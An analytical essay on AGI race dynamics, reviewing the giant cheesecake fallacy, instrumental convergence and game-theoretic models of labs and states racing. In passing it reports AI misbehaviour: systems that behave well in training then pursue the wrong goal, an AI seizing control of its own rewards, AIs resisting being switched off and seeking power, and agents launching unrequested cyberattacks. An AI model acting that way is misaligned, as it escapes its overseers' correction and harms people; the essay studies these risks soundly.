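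The fallacy also does not show that nobody is racing. People often act on bad arguments, and Naudé's account of how a race might start depends on this. Someone can see the fallacy clearly and still want to be first. Yudkowsky himself concluded that, if there is a first-mover effect, somebody has to build a friendly AI at the first attempt, ahead of any less careful competitor. A company that trusts itself more than its competitors could easily treat that as a reason to hurry, although hurrying might undermine the care it was relying on.

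The fallacy also matters much less when the prize is smaller. A firm that wants to sell a coding assistant can see whether customers keep paying for it, and an army can test whether a drone finds its target. Either may be disappointed without having staked everything on the goals of a system more powerful than itself. Profit and the military uses of narrow AI could therefore drive a build-up even if everyone involved understood the fallacy.

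### Whether developers can supply the motive

Developers can reply that they will not pick an AGI at random from all possible minds, but will train it to have the motives they want. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by Naudé, similarly regards AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting. If this works, the premise that power serves the builder will no longer be an assumption, because engineers will have made it true.

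Yudkowsky agreed that this was the task. An engineer who wants a bridge to stay up designs one that will, rather than arguing that bridges in general tend to. He worried that a system might behave well throughout development and then fail when its circumstances changed. He illustrated this with a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They used 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and the network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

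Yudkowsky admits that the story may be apocryphal, but the problem is real. The change that matters most for AGI comes when a system that people can correct becomes more capable than they are. If training has given the system the wrong goal, people might not notice until after that change.

Yudkowsky told the story in answer to Bill Hibbard, who had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognize human happiness and treat it as their reward. Yudkowsky warned that a superintelligence trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network does not hold for reinforcement learning in general. He recommended using people's expressions of agreement to strengthen the system's recognition of happiness. That might catch some mistakes early, but only if people keep giving feedback. Yudkowsky also thought a smarter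 AI could take control of its own rewards.

Training methods have changed greatly since then, but nobody has tried them on a system that could dominate every rival. A government or company that counts on an AGI's loyalty is therefore doing so before its builders have shown they can make it loyal.

Naudé distinguishes the control problem (alignment) from the political problem of getting the people who control an AGI to use it for the common good. An AGI could obey a company perfectly and still do little for the country whose government encouraged the company to hurry.

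### Whether almost any AGI would seek power

Pessimists fill in the missing motive differently. The 2014 article *Why we need friendly AI* predicts that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, acquire resources and improve themselves, because these things are useful for almost any final goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes and an AI that wanted to cure cancer could both use more money and electricity, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. If the prediction is right, we can expect an AI to seek power even if we don't know its final goal.

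*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges this argument. It objects that many statements of instrumental convergence conflate the claim that power might help agents achieve many different goals with the claim that those agents would pursue it. The second claim does not follow from the first. Becoming prime minister would help a person advance almost any cause, yet very few people try, because the attempt is demanding and would probably fail, and many have scruples about what it would involve. Predicting power-seeking therefore requires knowing something about an agent's opportunities and other goals, as well as how useful power would be.

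In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalized the question in decision theory and found at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He thought the idea might not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

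Tarsney's last point complicates the argument for racing, which depends on AGI being powerful enough to dominate every rival. That is the kind of system whose pursuit of power would be easiest to predict. A minister who doubts that AGI will be that powerful has less reason to fear its motives, but also less reason to race for it.

Optimists have also tried to argue from what an AI can do to what it will do. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses an argument by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon about the standard example of an AI that turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Superintelligence by definition covers nearly all fields, including ethical reasoning, so such an AI must be able to reason about ethics far better than we can, and might then see that it ought not to make the paperclips. But expecting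 it to act on that judgment repeats the giant cheesecake fallacy, because ethical reasoning is a capability, and people who can explain exactly why cheating is wrong sometimes cheat.

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that if AI could defeat all of humanity, we should already be worried, even before analyzing how it might form its goals, because we do not normally keep things around that could end civilization if they "tried". This is a sound reason for precaution, and it does not commit the fallacy because it claims only that something terrible might happen. But a government that reasons the same way about its rivals may race without knowing what they would do with AGI, because the worst possibility is so bad.

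### Whether machines have motives at all

Milton Mueller, who studies digital governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that talk of machine motives is itself anthropomorphic. Yudkowsky had partly conceded this in 2008, when he called the division between capability and motive useful but anthropomorphic. He suggested thinking instead about an "optimization process", a system that reliably steers events towards a small set of outcomes. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know, you cannot predict the turns, but you can predict where you will end up. A strong chess program's moves are likewise hard to foresee, but it will probably win.

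In these terms, the question for anyone racing to AGI is which outcomes the system would steer towards and whether its builder intended them. The question applies even if the system has no feelings or desires. The network in the tank story had none, and it still did not do what the army wanted. So even if AGI turned out to be merely a tool, as Mueller's objection might suggest, its power might not pass to its owner the way a missile's does. The argument for racing would be stronger if it did.

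## Models of teams competing for a single prize

Game theory offers a way to work out what sensible competitors would do if they all knew that whoever built AGI first would control it. A modeler gives each player some options and a payoff for every outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. Of the two models most relevant here, one deals with how much safety to give up for speed and the other with how much money to spend.

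### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams that are already racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

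A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so a team that is more than 1 behind a fully cautious leader cannot catch up by taking risks. When µ is close to 0, the teams are about equally capable, so risk-taking decides the race, and in equilibrium they take almost no precautions.

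When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level s, so each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But lowering safety also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and if µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

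Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

The most capable team wins in all three conditions, so cutting corners makes the outcome more dangerous without changing who wins. But a team that stopped cutting corners while the others continued would put itself at a disadvantage.

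More teams raise the risk because a team's missing precautions harm it only if it wins. When capabilities are unknown, each team wins half the time if there are two teams and a fifth of the time if there are five. A given cut in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, so each team cuts more. When capabilities are public, extra teams also raise the risk by narrowing the leader's margin. The average gap between the best team and the runner-up is µ/(n + 1), which in this example is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five.

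An exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Weak teams then take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

### What rivals know about one another

In this model, the harm from information is clearest when a leader knows exactly how far ahead it is. Suppose its capability is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's and enmity is 0.5. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.8, the runner-up can win with a safety level of almost 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to it. Staying behind is worth only 0.4, half of the leader's 0.8 chance of success, so the runner-up overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.6, overtaking and staying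 behind are both worth about 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake. The leader therefore chooses 0.6. In general, it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader that discovers a rival close behind will therefore take large risks. A leader that discovers it is far ahead can choose complete safety, but the two uninformed teams in the table had already done so, so information could only make them less safe. Knowing only one's own capability also does harm, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety more. In the two-team example, a team with capability 1, half the maximum, chooses a safety level of only 0.5.

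Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, never face a higher risk than teams that know only their own or everyone's. Either of the last two conditions can be the riskier one. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

A more serious limitation of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance, so a small lead only improves the odds. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but still cut corners if they learn that they are close. Unless small leads are very decisive, the reduction in competition is the stronger effect, and it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Real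 AI research involves much luck, so the warning against sharing this information is probably the least dependable of Armstrong and colleagues' results.

What the information is about also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously while they advance a technology, at a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm needs to know whether the other has stopped. If it can see this immediately, the race ends by a definite point, where the proportional gain in profit from going slightly further no longer exceeds the added risk. If it finds out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. Transparency helps in this case because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and stop too.

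The model of Armstrong and colleagues also applies to the second link in the chain from belief in scaling to an arms race, which is the belief that the first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage. The value of e would be near 1 for someone who expects the winner to dominate everyone, and much lower for someone who expects to copy the winner within months. With two ignorant teams and µ = 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%. So a change in beliefs about the prize can make a race much more dangerous even if the technology stays the same.

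But this model cannot explain why anyone races, because its teams cannot stay out and their capability is a matter of luck. In practice, a company can gain much of its capability by buying chips.

### Paying to take part

Naudé and Dimitri made spending the central choice in their 2020 model. It is an all-pay contest, a competition in which every entrant bears its costs and only the winner takes the prize. The prize is worth 1. A team that invests x while its rival invests y wins with probability

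p = a·x / (b + x + y)

The number a is the highest chance of success that the team's technology and know-how allow. The number b represents the difficulty of the research and equals the amount a team with no rival must invest to reach half of its highest chance. Each unit of investment costs c. The two teams' probabilities of success need not add up to 1, since AGI may be too hard for both.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team maximizes its chance of winning, p, as long as its expected profit from investing x, p − cx, is not negative. More spending always raises p, so a team invests until it expects only to break even. This happens when its own investment and its rival's add up to a/c − b, the team's competition coefficient, where a is its best chance of success, c is its cost per unit of investment and b is the difficulty of the research. If total investment exceeds a team's coefficient,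 that team expects to lose money on anything it spends.

If a leader has a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and c = 1, and a rival differs only in having a = 0.3, their coefficients are 0.3 and 0.2. If the rival invested 0.2, the leader would still find it worthwhile to add 0.1, bringing the total above the rival's ceiling. The rival would cut back and the leader would replace what the rival had cut, until the leader was investing 0.3 and the rival nothing. The leader would then win with probability 0.4 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.3, which exactly covers its costs. If the rival then invested 0.05, its chance of winning would be only 0.033, which would not cover its costs.

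The same reasoning applies to any number of teams. Only the team with the highest coefficient invests, and if no team's coefficient is above zero, none does. If several teams tie for the highest, they can share the investment in any proportion, but the total is the same as for one team. In *'Artificial general intelligence', economic development and public policy*, Naudé and Dimitri argue that the number of competing teams will probably never be very large. They call this "a positive conclusion" because more teams would make AGI harder to control, a concern that comes from Armstrong and colleagues. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that safety plays no part in the contest itself.

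### What happens when the leader wants profit

The result changes if the leader cares about profit instead of its chance of winning. A leader that spends until it breaks even expects no profit. One that wants profit stops earlier, when another unit of investment would cost more than it adds to the expected prize. Without a rival, the leader in the example would stop at 0.1, which is below the rival's ceiling of 0.2, so the rival enters.

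In the new equilibrium, the leader invests 0.075 and the rival, which still wants the highest chance of winning, invests 0.125. The rival has worse technology but is now more likely to win. The leader accepts this because it expects a profit of 0.025, while the rival breaks even.

Naudé and Dimitri's formula implies that when both teams seek profit, both enter and the leader invests about twice as much as the other team, though they do not work out this case themselves.

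| What the teams want | Leader invests | Rival invests | Leader's chance | Rival's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want the best chance of winning | 0.300 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| Leader wants profit, rival wants the best chance | 0.075 | 0.125 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Both want profit | 0.096 | 0.047 | 16% | 6% |

Total investment is highest when there is only one competitor. The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of how intense a race is, at least in this model, because a determined leader can spend so much that nobody else finds it worthwhile to take part.

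### Belief in scaling as a belief about difficulty

Naudé and Dimitri's contest fits the scaling hypothesis quite naturally, although they did not apply it that way. Someone who thinks that more compute will be enough to reach AGI expects money to bring progress reliably, and so would give b a low value. The value would be high for someone who thinks that AGI needs several unknown breakthroughs, and who therefore expects a given amount of money to achieve little.

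Suppose the leader has a = 0.4 and c = 1 as before, but at first believes that b is 0.3. Its coefficient is 0.1, so it invests 0.1. If it comes to believe in scaling and lowers its estimate of b to 0.1, it invests 0.3, three times as much. If it had initially put b at 0.4 or above, it would not have invested at all, so a change of belief alone can bring a company into the contest.

The numbers are invented, and the belief might also change the other parameters. A strong believer would probably also raise a, increasing investment further. But if everyone who believed in scaling tried to buy the same chips, c would rise, and doubling c from 1 to 2 would bring the leader's investment back down to 0.1.

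The application supports the claim that belief drives spending, but not that one competitor's spending drives another's. Teams that want the best chance of winning cut their own investment by one unit for every unit a rival invests, because each has a fixed limit on combined investment. In an arms race, teams would invest more when their rivals do, so the basic version of the contest contains no escalation.

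A leader that seeks profit can behave differently. The formula implies that it will at first respond to a rival by spending more, but only if b is below a/(4c), which is 0.1 in this example. If b is 0.02, a rival's investment of 0.08 makes the leader raise its own from about 0.07 to 0.1. A belief that scaling makes AGI easy could therefore lead competitors to escalate where they would otherwise deter one another, but only over part of the range and only for a team that wants profit.

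### Why several companies compete at once

The basic result does not fit what has happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies are also spending heavily. Exact ties between so many coefficients are very unlikely. Naudé and Dimitri read their result loosely to reconcile it with the evidence of the time. They noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in fields such as machine learning, and thought that perhaps half a dozen teams could seriously compete for AGI. But their proposition allows only one team unless there is a tie, and the three companies they named did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

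One possible explanation is that the companies want profit, in which case the same contest has room for more than one. Another is that they disagree about who is ahead. Naudé and Dimitri assume that every team knows its own parameters and its rival's. Suppose instead that two identical teams have a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and c = 1, but each believes the other's coefficient is only 0.2. Each expects the other to stay out, so each invests 0.3 and ends up with a 17% chance of winning a prize of 1. Total investment is twice what it would be if each knew the other's true coefficient. Founders who set out to beat Google presumably rate their own chances highly, so this may explain part of the spending.

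The assumption of a single prize is also doubtful, since coming second in a commercial market can still pay well. Adding a second prize to Naudé and Dimitri's contest raises investment but still leaves only the team with the highest adjusted coefficient, so the single prize alone does not explain that result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead gives every lab a business that keeps its value if there is no catastrophe, and assumes that arriving first improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize without guaranteeing it. In this model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

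Three labs can then race at the same time. In Gan's main scenario, each puts half of its compute into capabilities research, and they get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. Each lab spends a larger share of its compute on research when there are more labs, rising from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and the maximum of 95% with four. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend exactly half their compute on research. Research shares can also fall as labs join if each additional lab adds its own fixed amount of danger.

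Companies have another reason to stay in the race when they compete over many periods. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams split each round's income from intermediate products in proportion to their speed. If one of two teams becomes twice as fast as the other by skipping precautions, it takes two thirds of that round's income and the slower team still earns a third, unless someone finds out and the faster team's products go unused. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats AI as a repeated race in which each new version reduces the value of older ones. It estimates that, with rivals' strategies held fixed, companies invest too little, because a planner would value a small improvement in capability 17% more than the company making it does. Heavy spending by several firms could therefore be ordinary competition over products that quickly become obsolete.

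Naudé and Dimitri also assume that a team can avoid all losses by staying out. That is reasonable for losses from a failed investment but not for those from a catastrophe that harms everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for the timing of deployment. If all players bear the cost of a catastrophe equally, whoever causes it, that cost cancels out when a player compares moving first with letting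 a rival do so. The reasoning is much weaker for a firm whose withdrawal would slow the others or make a catastrophe less likely.

Most of these later models assume several firms are already racing, so they explain how the firms behave better than why there are several. How a firm reacts to its rivals would be better evidence of its motives than the number of competitors is. In Gan's model, when one of three evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times the value of the business that each lab keeps. If it is worth less, they speed up. If labs believe that AGI will bring a lasting lead, the prize is worth more to them relative to ordinary business, so they are more likely to match each other's pace, whether by slowing down or speeding up.

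## Arguments and models about rival states

A government may fear a rival's AGI more than any company does, but it can only join a race if it knows what to fund. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when AGI is a "Manhattan Project" away, meaning that progress is limited mainly by resources and no longer by ideas. At that point, a government that spent as heavily as the United States did on the first atomic bombs could reach AGI within a few years.

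### When money can buy AGI

In 1932, the American government could have spent 40% of GDP on nuclear weapons and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet broken the problem into parts that engineers could solve. By 1942 they had, so a large budget could save years. Levin and Maas call this later stage a runway. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020.

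They suggest six signs that AI research is nearing its own runway:

- Researchers have divided AGI into well-defined subproblems.
- They can estimate how much performance improves with more compute, data and training time.
- Progress depends more on hardware and software than on rare human insights.
- Teams can try several approaches at once, so one failure does not stop everything.
- Experiments give results quickly.
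- Laboratories and governments with inside knowledge suddenly change their behavior, for example by seeking far more money.

Levin and Maas recognized that if the scaling hypothesis is true, AI was already on the runway in 2020. They thought it more likely that AGI still needed basic research, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They also expected a sprint to AGI to cost more than private companies could afford, but companies have since announced projects on that scale, including Stargate. People with inside knowledge now behave as if money buys progress, which is the last sign, though they also need chips to serve customers. The second sign is only partly present, because scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict abilities.

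As in Naudé and Dimitri's contest model, a government that believes scaling will lead to AGI has more reason to spend than one that believes AGI depends on an unpredictable insight. It can also imagine its rival buying the same chips.

Levin and Maas therefore thought that incentives could change suddenly. As long as a government believes that no amount of money would produce AGI soon, it loses little by cooperating with others on AI. Once it believes that a sprint would work, it will probably reason that its rival can sprint too, and it may start first as a precaution. It might do so while still unsure that a sprint would work, and even if neither country wanted AGI for conquest. Governments can also wrongly conclude that a sprint would work, as Levin and Maas think the American defense research agency DARPA did when it spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative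 from 1983 to 1993.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

The premise that AGI would give a country a decisive advantage starts from the idea that AGI could do most kinds of work, including research. A country that ran many copies would speed up its economy and science, and could use both to build weapons. If the copies also improved AI, a small lead might grow quickly.

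Another premise is that an authoritarian winner would be especially dangerous, because it could make its rule permanent at home and extend it abroad. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he agrees with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger. He thinks projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are careful to prevent, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

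Aschenbrenner adds that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," because the United States could use part of it for extra work on alignment. A country that is only just ahead cannot pause without falling behind. He wanted Washington to use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. But he also thinks, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains, that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, which limits the time they can spend on safety.

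The American lead in AI may be too short to provide the extra time Amodei wants. He believes that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in model intelligence, despite a large American advantage in compute. If the gap is less than a year, most of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China.

Advocates of racing also argue that safety research needs powerful models to study. Amodei compares slowing down in 2023 to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. This was a good reason not to stop then, but it is a weaker reason to hurry now, since he describes today's models as an almost endless source of insight.

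### Why the same beliefs make a race dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant much of this. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments rationally put survival first, but they argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating. A government that expects to lose its independence to a rival's AI has a motive to attack before the AI is finished. An AI strong enough to defeat a nuclear power may also be too strong for its builders to control. If they do control it, they could use it against their own citizens, so a democracy that won the race might cease to be a democracy.

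Rendall and colleagues accept that Chinese policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. But the United States would then have much less reason to hurry, because a Chinese government that dismissed superintelligence would not be racing to build it.

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks for the United States in racing to superintelligence: it could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. If China is not already trying to get there first, an American sprint could persuade it to try, and it might succeed.

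A deliberate attack on a data center is hard to imagine between two nuclear powers, but war could start in other ways. A rival's AI is much harder to measure than its missiles, so two governments could disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win. They might also fear that AI will soon find their hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even from superintelligence. But an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Taiwan, whose status is already in dispute, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives the United States and China one more reason to fight over it.

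Specialists disagree about the overall effect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable, while Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition invites disaster.

Racing also makes it harder to keep control of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a test finds danger. Aschenbrenner would reply that a large lead lets a developer stop. But the country would have to build up that lead by racing and then choose to give it up. Rendall and colleagues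 doubt that the Trump administration would do so, since it has said it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment.

A lead in AI may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that an AI would have to be far ahead of its competitors to dominate them. A follower can train its model on the answers of the leader's model, or steal that model. People generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means secure against the most capable governments. An intelligence explosion might still put one country far ahead, but that is also when the builders would be most likely to lose control of their AI.

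Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This is a little unfair, since Amodei says only that China would be dangerous even if it avoided the alignment risks. The objection works better against the American side of the argument, which depends on American companies controlling what they build.

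Advocates of racing can reasonably reply that if China is going to race anyway, most of these dangers will exist whatever the United States does, and holding back would mainly make a Chinese victory more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that nobody can be certain a rival will race no matter what, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much influence each government has over the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

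### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other. In this situation, called a security dilemma, each arms for its own safety, and the other's response seems to confirm that it was right to worry. The problem is worst when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, which is often the case with AI. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into another country's, and a data center looks the same from a satellite in either case.

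Aschenbrenner and Amodei regard the American lead as a margin for safety, but Chinese leaders may see it as a closing window, to use Bauschard's comparison. If they thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act before the lead became permanent.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to destroy his specialty, but reasoned that other companies would develop it even if he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Liu was writing about companies and his own career, so his post is poor evidence of what the Chinese government thinks, but his reasoning closely resembles Amodei's with the two sides reversed.

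### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The 2026 post *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up the popular version as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't." Levin and Maas expected this dilemma to begin once governments saw a clear path to AGI. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which a country would rather hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same.

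Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might assume, then change them to reflect their own arguments. The table shows one country's payoff in each case. Only the order of the numbers within a column is supposed to matter.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
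| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

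In the trust dilemma, racing is a country's best choice only if its rival races. If both countries expect restraint, neither has a reason to race, but if both expect a race, both will race. Taken literally, the numbers imply that a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from one column to the other in three steps. They lower the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. After these two steps, a country gets 3 whether it races or holds back against a restrained rival, and it still does better by racing against a rival that races, so racing remains the safer choice. Only the last step, raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, gives a country a reason to prefer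 restraint. They justify this step by the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, so someone who accepts all their claims about danger but doubts that the two countries can cooperate could reasonably still favor racing.

### When cooperation is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the think tank RAND, uses a model to work out what distinguishes the two games. Two identical countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country will build AGI first and receive A, while the other will receive a smaller amount, B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, conflict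 and loss of control.

By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains from this if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In that case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a coordination game like the trust dilemma, and both mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are stable.

Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Accelerating is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the harm is below 2. A harm smaller than the difference between winning and losing can deter acceleration because accelerating improves a country's chances by only 25 percentage points. If the winner's prize rose to 100, the threshold would rise to 24.5. Belief in a decisive advantage can therefore make restraint unstable when it would otherwise be stable.

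In this model, once one country has accelerated, both will suffer the harm anyway, so it no longer affects the other country's choice. Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing, and one overconfident government is enough to start a race. If one government thinks the harm is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will accelerate whatever the second does, and the second will accelerate too if it realizes this.

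### When a race harms the winner too

Katja Grace's question of whether going fast is in a racer's own interest matters more if two racers are more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but do not analyze it. The table applies their formula to the example above, and its last column gives the results if the harm is 3 when one country accelerates and 6 when both do.

| What happens | Harm is 1 | Harm is 3 | Harm is 3 from one, 6 from both |
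|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma with a harm of 1 and a coordination game with a constant harm of 3. In the last column, a country does better at the baseline pace even if its rival accelerates (1 instead of 0), so "they will build it anyway" is no longer a reason to race.

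In this example, holding back is the better reply only if the second racer adds more than 2 to the danger. A second racer could add a great deal if it pushes a fairly careful leader into cutting corners, as close competitors do in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. It would add much less if the leader was already reckless.

The result also depends on how bad the government thinks losing would be. If B falls from 2 to −10, accelerating becomes worth 5, which is more than the extra harm of 3, so the government will race again. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Grace's argument is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks this way, unless that person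 also believes racing would probably not prevent the defeat.

### Repeated choices and the distance to AGI

Countries can also change their pace as they go. Abraham and colleagues therefore study a version in which AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries choose again if it does not. Each could promise to keep to the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently.

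This threat can make restraint stable even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The example with a harm of 1 shows this, assuming the countries' pace doesn't affect what they earn before AGI arrives. A country that cheats gains an advantage worth 2 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Otherwise both accelerate, and the cheating country has brought on the harm without gaining the advantage. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 50%.

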